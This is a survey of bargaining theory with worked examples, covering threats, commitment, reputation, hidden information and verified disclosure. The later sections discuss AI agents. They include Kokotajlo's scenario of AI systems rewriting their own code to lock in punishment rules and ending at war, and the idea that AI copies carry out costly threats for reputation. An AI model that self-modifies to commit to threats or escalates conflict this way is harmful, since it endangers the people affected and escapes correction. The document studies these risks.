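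When players can make side payments, the efficient deals form a straight line along which one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. The Kalais point out that on such a line, all the major bargaining solutions recommend raising both players' payoffs equally from the threat point. Side payments would therefore have settled the normative disagreement over assets X and Y. Under either agent's rule, A would take X, B would take Y, and A would pay B 1 unit, so each would get 7 of the maximum total of 14.

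Side payments can also make threats more profitable. Suppose A can attack in the two-asset case. Without payments, the Nash solution stays at (8, 6), because A already has all of X and could gain more only by taking part of Y. B would lose 3 units for every unit A gained that way. With payments, the threat raises A's share from 7 to 8.5.

The Kalais also show that the CoCo value is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. For games in which both players know all the payoffs, there are five:

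- **Efficiency:** the players' values add up to the highest possible total.
- **Shift invariance:** adding a constant to a player's payoff in every outcome adds the same constant to its value.
- **Payoff dominance:** a player that gets more than the other in every outcome has the larger value.
- **Redundant strategies:** adding an option that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
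- **Monotonicity in strategies:** an extra option never lowers a player's value.

Monotonicity in strategies is the most questionable of these. Nash's axioms for the 1953 model include a similar condition, that a player can't do better by giving up some of its options. The Kalais defend monotonicity from the standpoint of an arbitrator, who wants players to reveal their options so that the total can be as large as possible. That is a good reason to reward options that can increase the total. A's attack can't increase it, yet the rule gives A 1.5 units for being able to attack. A later proposal, the ROSE value, is meant to remove this reward.

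The rule also treats withholding help the same as doing harm. The full-length version of *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the case of a player who can give up $1 to bring the other $3. Under the CoCo solution, the player does this and receives $2 in return, leaving each with $1. Many people would find that payment fair and the payment to A extortionate, but the formula has no term that distinguishes them.

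The threat-based value counts what a threat would cost the agent making it. Measuring each agent's strength by the payoff it can secure on its own would overstate A's power. A can always secure 0 by not attacking, while B can secure only −4, so splitting the surplus over (0, −4) would give A 7. But no single course of action leaves A at 0 and B at −4. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) extends the threat-based value to any number of players, and an earlier version stresses that the value accounts for the costs that "spoilers" impose on themselves. With more than two players, the method pits every possible group against everyone else in a game of pure conflict.

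The Kalais offer the CoCo value as guidance for an arbitrator, or for players who want to settle a dispute themselves, rather than as a prediction. The value requires binding agreements, side payments and players who care only about their average payoff in money. The competitive game must also be simple enough to solve, which rules out chess.

### Who enforces the threats?

Nash's model depends on an umpire who enforces both the deal and the threats. The threats need enforcing because, as Nash wrote, "to execute the threat will not be something A would want to do". Without an umpire, B could ignore A's threat, since A would only lose a unit by attacking after talks had failed, and the two would return to an even split. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, objected that committing to a threat is in principle voluntary, and studied versions of the model in which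 the players decide whether to commit.

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, show how to do without enforced threats. In their model the agents keep acting while they bargain, as two countries do when they impose tariffs on each other during trade talks. Either agent can accept the other's offer at any time, and a binding contract then fixes what both do from then on. Almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium of this game, so theory alone predicts very little. Abreu and Pearce therefore add a small chance that each agent is stubborn, meaning it follows a fixed plan and never accepts less than a certain share. They assume that one possible plan for each agent is to demand the share that Nash's threat model recommends and to carry out the recommended threat until the other agrees.

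Ordinary agents can now pretend to be stubborn. Both do, which starts a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give in. To see who has the advantage, suppose A and B have 10 units to divide every year and can attack each other continuously until they agree. A follows Nash's model by demanding 5 and attacking. B also attacks, but demands 6.

- **B's position:** waiting leaves B at −5 a year when it could accept 5, so it costs B 10 a year. If A gives in, B gains 1 a year from then on.
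- **A's position:** waiting leaves A at −5 when it could accept 4, so it costs A 9 a year. If B gives in, A also gains 1 a year.

In equilibrium, each agent gives in at a rate that makes the other just willing to wait. B loses more by waiting, so A must give in at a higher rate than B, by a ratio of 10 to 9. This helps A, because the likelier an agent was to give in, the more its holding out suggests that it really is stubborn, and so A's reputation grows faster than B's. But the equilibrium requires both reputations to reach certainty at the same moment, so B must give in at the very start with some probability. If it doesn't give in then, its reputation jumps enough to make up the difference.

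If each agent initially sees a one-in-a-million chance that the other is stubborn, then by the paper's formula B accepts A's offer at once about 75 per cent of the time. At one in a trillion the figure is 94 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero. Had B asked for 6 without attacking, it would have lost 9 a year by waiting and A only 5, and B would have given in at once 99.8 per cent of the time. A bargainer in this model does best to ask for a moderate share and, while waiting, to hurt the other side without hurting itself too much. Abreu and Pearce prove that the agents' payoffs approach those of Nash's threat model, even if some stubborn agents follow complicated plans that respond to the other side's behaviour.

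Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, supported Nash's solution to bargaining with threats by developing a suggestion about equilibrium selection that Nash had made but not pursued. They describe the enforcement of threats as "much less problematic" in a long relationship with contracts than in Nash's one-off game. Their model still needs a court to enforce the deal, but reputation enforces the threats. The result depends on contracts because, as Abreu and Pearce note, without them an agent can't guarantee the other any share of the future, and there are again many equilibria.

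None of these theories predicts how often bargaining fails. In Nash's model and the Kalais', threats affect the terms of a deal that the agents are certain to reach, so nobody carries one out. Abreu and Pearce come closer to modelling failure. If the chance of stubbornness is one in a million, B holds out at the start in a quarter of cases. The agents then attack each other until one gives in, which takes about a year on average at an interest rate of 5 per cent. But their theorem concerns the limiting case where these delays disappear, and even outside that case each agent knows what the other would accept if it were not stubborn.

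## Why would an agent carry out a threat that hurts it too?

The standard answer is that a rational agent would not. Suppose A and B have already divided the 10 units evenly, and A now demands 3 of B's 5 units and threatens to attack if B refuses. If B gives in, A ends with 8 and B with 2. If B refuses and A does nothing, both keep 5. If B refuses and A attacks, A ends with 4 and B with 1. Once B has refused, attacking would leave A with 4 units instead of 5, so A will not attack. B can work this out in advance, so it refuses.

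Nash equilibrium alone doesn't rule out the threat. If A plans to attack after a refusal and B plans to give in, neither gains by changing only its own plan. B would get 1 instead of 2 by refusing, and planning to attack doesn't lower A's payoff because B never refuses. In 1965 Selten introduced a stricter test called subgame perfection, which requires the agents' plans to form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including those the agents don't expect to reach. After a refusal, A gets 4 by attacking and 5 by holding back, so a plan to attack fails the test. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, B refuses and A holds back.

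A threat is credible if the agent would want to carry it out when the time came. Some threats are credible without any special effort, such as a shop's promise to match a rival's price cuts when it would do so anyway. A's threat is different because carrying it out would hurt A. The argument that A's threat isn't credible assumes that A decides afresh after B refuses, that A cares only about this one encounter, and that B knows A's payoffs. The last assumption may not hold if A has private information about its payoffs.

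### Giving up the power to retreat

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that an agent can gain by making itself unable to back down. In the example, A's threat isn't credible because A can still hold back after B refuses. Suppose A first deposits 2 units with a third party and forfeits them if B refuses and A doesn't attack. After a refusal, A would now get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back, so the threat is credible. B does better to give in, and A recovers its deposit and ends with 8. Any deposit larger than 1 unit would work. A still doesn't want to attack, but it has a reason to commit to attacking because it expects the threat to succeed.

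The same method works for an ordinary demand. In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. If the seller knows about the bet and would still gain by selling at $16,000, she has to take that price or lose the sale.

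One side can commit itself by visibly giving up its last chance to avoid the bad outcome. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before wage talks, so that management can see the officials would lose their jobs if they settled for less than they demanded. A government can negotiate under a law that the legislature won't meet in time to change. An army can burn the bridges behind it. A driver going too fast to stop leaves the other driver to prevent the crash.

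A commitment made by contract can be weak because the other side may be able to pay to have the contract cancelled. The seller of the house can offer a small sum to the person who took the buyer's bet in return for cancelling it. If that person refuses, she can threaten to sell at $16,000, in which case the bet pays nothing. Schelling notes that the buyer could make this harder by betting with many people, since the seller would have to negotiate with them all.

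The target of a threat can also bind itself. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver can't switch off the alarm and lock. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which gave people a reason to refuse. The secret ballot leaves voters unable to prove how they voted, so nobody can reliably punish them for voting the wrong way. But the target has to commit before the threatener does, because committing to refuse after that only ensures that the threatener carries out the threat.

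### When both sides commit

Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If a buyer and seller there bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. When the buyer has committed to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000, the deal fails, even though both would have preferred any price in between to no sale.

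*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) formalizes this idea. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much backing down would hurt it. A union leader, for example, may not know how angrily the members would react to a retreat until after announcing a demand. Each bargainer then decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick, neither gets anything. Crawford found that when backing down is unlikely enough to cause great harm, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown.

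A simplified version of the model by Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, makes the temptation easy to calculate. Suppose each agent has a 20 per cent chance of being unable to retreat, and otherwise can retreat for free. If both retreat, each takes what the other offered and they share whatever is left over. If A and B both demand 5, they agree at once. But if B demands 5, A can do better by demanding 6:

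| Who can retreat | Probability | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 64% | 5.5 |
| Only B | 16% | 6 |
| Only A | 16% | 5 |
| Neither agent | 4% | 0 |

A averages 5.28, which is more than 5. B has the same temptation, and in one equilibrium both demand 6. They then fail to agree 4 per cent of the time and average 4.8 each. Dutta proves that every equilibrium of this version carries a risk of breakdown whenever the chance of being unable to retreat is below one half, because the risk is then too small to deter a slightly greedy demand.

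### Ellingsen and Miettinen's result

Breakdown is far more common in the model in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008). Each agent can stay flexible or pay a small cost, say 0.1 units for each of A and B, to commit to a demand. If both stay flexible, they split the 10 units evenly. If only one commits, the other accepts what is left. If both commit to incompatible demands, both get 0 and still pay the cost.

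Ellingsen and Miettinen rule out any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other agent does, and then look for more such strategies among those that remain. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, summarises the argument, which has two steps:

1. **Committing to 5 is pointless.** A flexible agent gets 5 if the other is also flexible or has committed to 5, without paying the cost. Committing to less is worse still. Any commitment worth making must therefore be for more than 5.
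2. **Committing to anything between 5 and 10 is also a mistake.** Take a commitment to 8, and compare it with a gamble in which A commits to all 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays flexible. If B is flexible, the commitment to 8 brings A 7.9 and the gamble averages 8.92. If B has committed to more than 5, the commitment to 8 always causes a clash, while the gamble causes one only 80 per cent of the time and costs less on average. The gamble is better in both cases, and a similar gamble beats every other demand between 5 and 10.

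Each agent's remaining options are to stay flexible or commit to taking everything. The table shows A's average payoff when commitments always hold and when each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. An agent whose commitment fails remains flexible.

| A's average payoff | B stays flexible | B commits to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitments always hold:** A stays flexible | 5 | 0 |
| **Commitments always hold:** A commits to 10 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
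| **Each fails 10% of the time:** A stays flexible | 5 | 0.5 |
| **Each fails 10% of the time:** A commits to 10 | 9.4 | 0.85 |

If commitments always hold, there are three possible outcomes. In two of them, one agent commits and takes everything while the other stays flexible. These deals are lopsided, but they waste only what the agent gives up to commit. In the third, each agent commits with probability 0.98, so they clash 96 per cent of the time and average just 0.1 units each.

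If each commitment holds with probability 0.9, each agent does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to try. They clash if both commitments hold, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability q, the probability of conflict is q². Here each agent averages 0.85 units, whereas each would have had 5 if neither could commit.

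A small chance of failure therefore removes the two outcomes in which one agent gives way. A has no reason to resist if B's commitment is certain to hold, but if it might fail, committing too gives A a 9 per cent chance of being the only one whose commitment holds and so taking everything. Committing against a committed opponent gains A an average of 5q(1 − q) before the cost, which is 0.45 here. If commitments held 99 per cent of the time, the gain would be only about 0.05. Both agents would still commit if the cost were lower than that, and they would clash 98 per cent of the time.

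The result also depends on a clash being hardly worse than giving up all 10 units. An agent gets 0 either way, apart from the cost of committing. Suppose instead that a clash led to mutual attack, leaving each agent at −5 before that cost. With q = 0.9, A would average −3.2 by committing against a committed B and 0.5 by staying flexible, so it would rather give way. The game would be Chicken again, and the agents could agree on a lopsided deal. The 81 per cent figure therefore applies better to stalled negotiations than to wars.

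Another crucial assumption is that commitments last. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random times. The bargainers still begin with incompatible demands, but they reach a deal once one side's commitment has lapsed, so they lose time rather than the whole surplus. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) assumes that all commitments expire after each round and that the agents take turns making offers. Agreement is then immediate, because the agent making the offer can match its offer to the other's commitment and gains nothing by giving up utility to make a commitment of its own.

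The agents may also care about the precedent a deal sets. In Pei's model, two agents bargain repeatedly, and each division becomes the default for the next round. If they are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to an equal share in almost every round. Giving way now would weaken an agent's position in later rounds, so the other's commitment to taking everything is less likely to succeed.

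People may be less aggressive than the one-round theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide €12 and let one or both make a binding commitment first. Most people who committed asked for about half, and almost all pairs agreed in late rounds. But these commitments always held, so the experiment did not test the case where conflict occurs with probability q².

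### Dutta's model of costly concession

Commitment leads to agreement in a different model by Dutta, whose one-round version appears in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012). Two agents announce demands, and if these are incompatible, each chooses whether to stick to its demand or concede. Conceding carries a known penalty that rises with the amount conceded. If both stick, both get 0.

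Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units, and each loses a further 4 units for every unit it concedes from its demand. A demands 6 and expects B to demand 4, but B can do better by demanding 5.1, which puts the total 1.1 over the limit. If B then conceded, it would get 4 and lose 4.4, ending at −0.4, so it would rather stick to its demand and get 0. If A conceded, it would get 4.9 and lose 4.4, ending at 0.5, so it would rather concede, and B gets 5.1. A's high demand strengthens B's commitment by leaving B too little to gain from conceding.

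This limits how unequal a stable deal can be. If each agent loses 1 unit by conceding a unit, A's share in equilibrium can be anywhere from 3.33 to 6.67. With a loss of 4 the range is 4.44 to 5.56, and with a loss of 9 it is 4.74 to 5.26. As the loss grows without limit, only the even split remains.

Part of the equilibrium selection problem remains. If A and B are expected to demand 5 each and B asks for 5.5 instead, the concession stage has two equilibria, one in which A concedes and one in which B does. The even split is stable only if both agents expect whichever one raised its demand to back down.

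Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extends the model to any number of rounds. If neither agent concedes, both make new demands in the next round, and delay reduces the value of a deal. Dutta first considers agents who know each other well enough to avoid any plan if both would prefer another they might follow. These agents agree immediately. When conceding hurts both agents very much, their deal is close to the one Kalai proposed in 1977, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion. The egalitarian solution is the special case in which the gains are equal. In Dutta's model, the proportion depends on how patient the agents are and how much conceding hurts each of them. If they are equally patient but conceding hurts A twice as much as B, A gets 6.67 and B gets 3.33.

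Agents who know each other less well may take longer to agree. In some equilibria, they start with incompatible demands and moderate them over several rounds. The delay reduces their utility, but its length is limited.

Dutta's model differs from Ellingsen and Miettinen's mainly in what decides whether a commitment holds. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model it is chance, and the odds are the same for a demand of 6 as for a demand of 10, so an agent that commits might as well ask for everything. In Dutta's model each agent decides whether to stick to its demand after seeing both demands. A greedier demand makes the other agent less willing to concede, so it helps to ask for less.

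Uncertainty about the cost of retreating is not enough to make conflict possible again. In the 2011 paper, Dutta studied agents who don't know this cost when they make their demands but learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. If both face the same cost and it can take any value in a continuous range, they always agree. If the cost is either zero or prohibitive, they can fail to agree, because the size of a demand may no longer affect who retreats.

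An early draft by Dutta questioned whether a random device could force an agent to back down regardless of what the other did, because even an agent that could retreat without penalty would want to hold its position if it saw the other retreating. The objection is weaker for software. A company might give its agent a fixed minimum and sometimes override it for unrelated reasons, which would be close to Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumption. An agent that weighs what it would lose by each concession would be closer to Dutta's.

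### Commitment races

All these models fix when the agents can commit. If the agents can choose when, each has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this danger for advanced AI systems. An agent that considers only future consequences will give in to a credible commitment it learns about, however unfairly the other agent gained its advantage. It will also make such commitments itself if it expects others to give in. Two agents of this kind will each want to commit before learning what the other has done.

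The outcome depends on whether an agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own. If A finds out that B has committed to 6, A's best reply is to accept 4, but if A commits to 6 before finding out, it may get 6 instead. Schelling noticed that a negotiator who is known to be unreachable has a related advantage, because no message from the other side can deter him from committing.

Suppose A and B can each commit to demanding 60 per cent of the units before either can verify what the other has done. If both commit, their demands are incompatible and they attack each other. If neither commits, they split the units evenly.

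| Commitment race | B waits | B commits to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **A commits to 6** | 6, 4 | −5, −5 |

A does better by committing if it thinks the chance that B will commit is below 10 per cent. The incentives are the same as in Chicken, so in the equilibrium where both randomise they again clash once in a hundred encounters. But a clash is much more likely if the agents misjudge each other. If each is 95 per cent sure that the other will wait, each expects 5.45 from committing and 4.95 from waiting, so both commit and both receive −5. If A had been able to verify B's commitment before making its own, it would have waited and received 4. Verification after both had committed would not help unless they had made their commitments conditional on each other's.

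An agent that commits early has also had less time to learn about the world and the other agents in it. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts demanding more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Years later they meet and end up at war. This is another case of normative disagreement, but the agents can no longer settle it by argument because each has locked in its rule.

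An agent could escape the race by refusing to reward anyone for committing first, no matter how much it loses by refusing. It would then not be a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense. Others who knew this would have little reason to commit against it. But the agents in the war had tried something similar, and it failed because they disagreed about what counted as bullying. Resisting unfair demands is safe only if both sides have compatible views of what is unfair, or punish violations lightly enough to survive a mistake.

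Kokotajlo called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and didn't say that disastrous commitments were the default outcome. He replied to the objection that costly fights are rare among people by pointing out that an AI system might commit itself simply by changing its code. People also have to worry about how others will treat them afterwards, but a very powerful AI system might not.

### Reputation

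An agent may also carry out a threat for the sake of its reputation. If A attacks after B refuses, it loses 1 unit now but may persuade later targets to give in, and each one that does brings A 3 units. With one later target, the attack is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the target gives in by more than about 33 percentage points. With ten, an increase of just over 3 percentage points for each is enough.

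Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue over an accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has many future claims and must avoid seeming easy to refuse. A union that deals with many employers has the same advantage over a company that deals with only one union.

This logic breaks down if everyone knows which target is the last, because A then has no reputation left to protect and no reason to attack that target. The last target will therefore refuse whatever happened before. Attacking the target before it would then achieve nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier target, back to the first. Selten pointed out this paradox in 1978, but doubted that real people would behave that way. This backward reasoning can fail if nobody knows when the encounters will end, or if targets suspect that A might simply like revenge.

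A victim also has a reputation to protect. If A's threat is real, refusing leaves B with 1 unit instead of 2, but it could save B 3 units each time it deters a future threat. Kokotajlo thinks this incentive usually protects people from bullies, because a child who hands over lunch money today may have to do so again tomorrow. But if A is protecting a reputation for attacking and B is protecting one for refusing, each has a reason to go through with the fight.

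AI agents could have unusually strong reasons to carry out a threat that hurts them too. Thousands of copies of one model may negotiate at once, and anyone who sees one copy back down learns something about how the others will behave. A copy might therefore carry out its threat for the sake of the others, even if it would gain by conceding in its own negotiation.

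## How much of the failure comes from hidden information?

Two agents can agree on how to bargain and still fail to make a deal because one can't tell what the other would accept. Equilibrium selection is a separate problem. If A expects (6, 4) and B expects (4, 6), they clash even when each knows the other's payoffs exactly. To set equilibrium selection aside, suppose both agree that A makes a single offer and B either accepts it or fights. Bargaining can then fail only if A misjudges what B would accept.

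Suppose also that a fight is for all 10 units and costs each side 1. B is strong with probability s. A strong B wins 80 per cent of fights, so fighting is worth 8 − 1 = 7 to it. A weak B wins 40 per cent, so fighting is worth 3. If A knew which it faced, it would offer exactly that much, B would accept, and they would never fight. Without that knowledge A has two sensible offers:

- **Offer 7.** Either type accepts, and A keeps 3 for certain.
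- **Offer 3.** A weak B accepts and A keeps 7. A strong B fights, which leaves A with 1 on average. A's overall average is 7(1 − s) + s = 7 − 6s.

The second offer is better for A when 7 − 6s is more than 3, which means when s is below 2/3.

| Chance that B is strong | A's average if it offers 7 | A's average if it offers 3 | Chance of a fight | Average units burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 5.8 | 20% | 0.4 |
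| 50% | 3 | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 3 | 3.4 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |

Hidden information causes all of the waste here. Fights become more common as a strong B becomes more likely, until A stops making the risky offer and fights no longer happen. More destructive fights also make A more careful. If each side lost 4 units in a fight instead of 1, A would make the risky offer only when s was below 1/3, though each fight would then destroy 8 units in total instead of 2.

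The agents fight after B refuses 3, even though the refusal shows that B is strong and both would now prefer a deal. But if a refusal brought a better offer, a weak B would refuse too. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) studies this in a similar model, where A is unsure how much B would lose by fighting. Letting A make another offer could delay agreement, but the less the agents lost from delay, the more they behaved as they would with a single offer.

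Other procedures help only in some cases. A procedure that always prevented fights would have to give both types of B the same average share, because otherwise the type due to get less would imitate the other. That share would have to be at least 7, leaving A at most 3. But A can average 5 − 4s by fighting whichever type it faces, which is more than 3 when s is below 1/2. In that range, no procedure can rule out fights as long as A is free to start one and can't check B's claims. When s is between 1/2 and 2/3, a procedure can always prevent fights, but A does better with the risky offer if A gets to make the only offer.

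### Fearon's explanation of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that both lose something by fighting. Suppose two sides dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would cost each side $20. War is then worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. Fearon proved that such deals always exist if the odds of victory have some true value, neither side likes gambling, and the sides can divide what they are fighting over.

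The sides may still miss these deals if they disagree about the odds. If each is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. But Fearon didn't think such disagreement was enough to explain war. Two rational sides with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so if they disagree, at least one knows something the other doesn't. Both could then gain by sharing what they know, so a full explanation must include what stops them.

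Fearon argues that each side has a motive to misrepresent its private information. In the worked case, a weak B would get 7 instead of 3 if A believed it was strong. A weak B and a strong B would therefore both claim to be strong, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proved that if announcements don't themselves affect either side's payoff, they change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, except perhaps in equilibria where A chooses its demand at random.

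In July 1914, Russian officials told Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders largely discounted it because Russia would have had reason to say the same if it were bluffing. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Japan had a different problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about the quality of its own army. If Japan had simply announced that its chances were better than Russia thought, Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

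A signal can be convincing if a weaker side would not want to send it. Mobilising troops can work because it creates a real danger of war, which a side less willing to fight would be more anxious to avoid. Proving resolve this way can therefore cause a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

Fearon's other main explanation, the inability to commit, requires no hidden information. Two sides may know of a deal that both prefer to war but not trust each other to keep it. For example, a declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state can't commit to not demanding more once it is stronger.

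Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, found a cause of conflict outside Fearon's list. In his model, both sides know each other's preferences, but one sees only roughly how much the other has claimed. For instance, a state may not be able to tell whether a rival's new installation is civilian or military. If the state never fought over such claims, the rival would claim more, so in equilibrium the state sometimes fights. The risk of conflict falls as claims become easier to observe.

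### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Hidden information also blocks ordinary trade, and for a wide class of cases no bargaining procedure can fully solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, under these conditions:

- **Private values:** each side knows what the object is worth to itself and treats the other's value as a random draw, independent of its own.
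- **Overlapping ranges:** each side's value can fall anywhere within a continuous range, with positive probability density throughout, and the two ranges overlap.
- **Risk neutrality:** both sides care only about their average gain, counting the object at its value in money.
- **Voluntary participation:** each side, knowing its own value, expects not to lose by taking part.
- **No subsidy:** no outsider puts in money.

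Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object always ends up with whichever side values it more. This holds for haggling, sealed bids and every other procedure, because any equilibrium of any procedure has an equivalent in which both sides honestly report their values to a broker. It is therefore enough to show that no equilibrium with honest reporting achieves that outcome.

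Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Efficient trade would create an average gain of $16.67. An efficient scheme must leave the buyer an average gain of $16.67 to stop her from understating her value, and must leave the seller the same to stop him from overstating his. Together these gains are twice what trade creates, so an outsider would have to supply the missing $16.67.

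The best procedure without a subsidy achieves trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. In one such procedure, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium the seller asks for two-thirds of his value plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of hers plus $8.33. If the object is worth $40 to him and $60 to her, he asks for $51.67 and she offers $48.33, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail. These are the trades that would gain less than $25, so the loss is only about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

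Efficient trade is sometimes possible when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, with each party's two values equally likely. A fixed price of $2 then produces every worthwhile trade and no others. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can also be possible when the parties are sufficiently averse to risk. Even where efficient trade is impossible, the loss may be limited. McAfee (2007) proves in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that if the seller's median value is below the buyer's, they lose at most half of the possible gains because of private information.

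### Pretending never to yield

An agent can also hide whether it is willing to compromise. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, developed the idea behind the stubborn agents in Abreu and Pearce's model of threats. Ordinary agents imitate stubborn ones in both models, but in Abreu and Gul's, waiting hurts them only by delaying agreement. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, explains that when an ordinary bargainer stops imitating a stubborn one, this basically amounts to conceding.

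Suppose A and B both demand 6 of the 10 units, and delay reduces the value of a deal by 5 per cent a day. A could accept 4 now, so it loses 0.2 units for each day it waits. If B gives in, A gains 2. A is therefore just willing to wait if B gives in at a rate of 10 per cent a day, and the same holds for B. On average, one of them gives in after about five days. An ordinary agent gets 4 on average, no more than if it gave in immediately, so together they lose at least 2 units to delay. If each had demanded 8, they would have lost at least 6.

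This loss hardly depends on how common stubborn agents are. If both agents are locked into demanding 6, it is still about 2 units when each has only a one-in-a-million chance of being stubborn. The result changes when agents can moderate their opening demands by choosing which stubborn type to imitate. Abreu and Gul show that if many such types exist and all are rare, delay almost disappears and the shares depend on patience. Equally patient agents get about 5 each, while an agent that loses value from delay half as fast as the other gets about 6.67. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory and found that people do imitate stubborn types.

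### If agents could prove facts about themselves

The weak B in the worked case can imitate a strong one only because A has no way to check. AI agents might be able to show each other evidence that people can't, such as parts of their own code. Sometimes being able to prove a fact is enough to make agents reveal it. If strength comes in many degrees and agents can prove theirs without giving anything up, the strongest have a reason to do so. Others then judge the agents who stay silent by the average strength of that group, which gives the strongest of them a reason to prove theirs too, and so on down. Economists call this unravelling.

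Being able to prove its strength can also hurt a side. If B is strong with probability 0.8, A offers 7 to both strong and weak types, and nobody fights. If a strong B can prove its strength and does so, A concludes that a silent B is weak and offers it only 3. A weak B then loses 4 units, even though there was no fighting to prevent. In another equilibrium, nobody proves anything and A still offers 7. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) similarly concludes that, in a broad class of games, evidence makes the outcome harder to predict and leaves its holder worse off in some equilibria.

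Evidence is less persuasive if the party presenting it may have selected it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to one public test but can run more in private and show only some of the results. If the audience is unsure enough about how many more tests the sender could run, and the sender could gain from picking among them, the sender always does worse than if the public test were the only one.

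Proving one fact may also reveal another that the other side can exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of a country that can prove its military strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. In the worked case, suppose A could use that discovery for a sneak attack that added 1 unit to its own payoff and subtracted 2 from B's, even after a deal. A strong B that admitted inspectors and accepted 7 would then end with 5. It can get 7 by keeping them out and fighting, so it does, and the fights continue.

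DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each agent submits a program that sets how it will act and whether it will reveal its private information, depending on the program the other agent submits. If the programs are compatible, both agents reveal what they know and carry out a deal based on it. If one agent submits an incompatible program, the other reveals nothing to it and punishes it. B could then prove its strength only to an A that had committed to making an acceptable offer and not exploiting the weak point.

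Making a deal depend on verified facts can provably support any feasible outcome, including every efficient one, as long as each agent expects at least as much as it could secure while the other was punishing it. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which concerns agents that can lie about their values. Here, verification stops a weak agent from posing as a strong one, so the scheme doesn't have to reward honesty.

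The requirements are hard to meet. Each agent must be able to verify that the program it sees controls the other's behaviour, without reading the other's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where they inspect each other and report only what both programs allow. If a copy tries to leak anything else, the environment deletes its contents. They acknowledged that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency and power to commit. Developers might also have to coordinate, because an agent's commitments may be encoded in a neural network that an independently trained agent can't interpret. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* asks how hard it would be for even an agent with explicitly written goals to prove how much it values conflict relative to peace.

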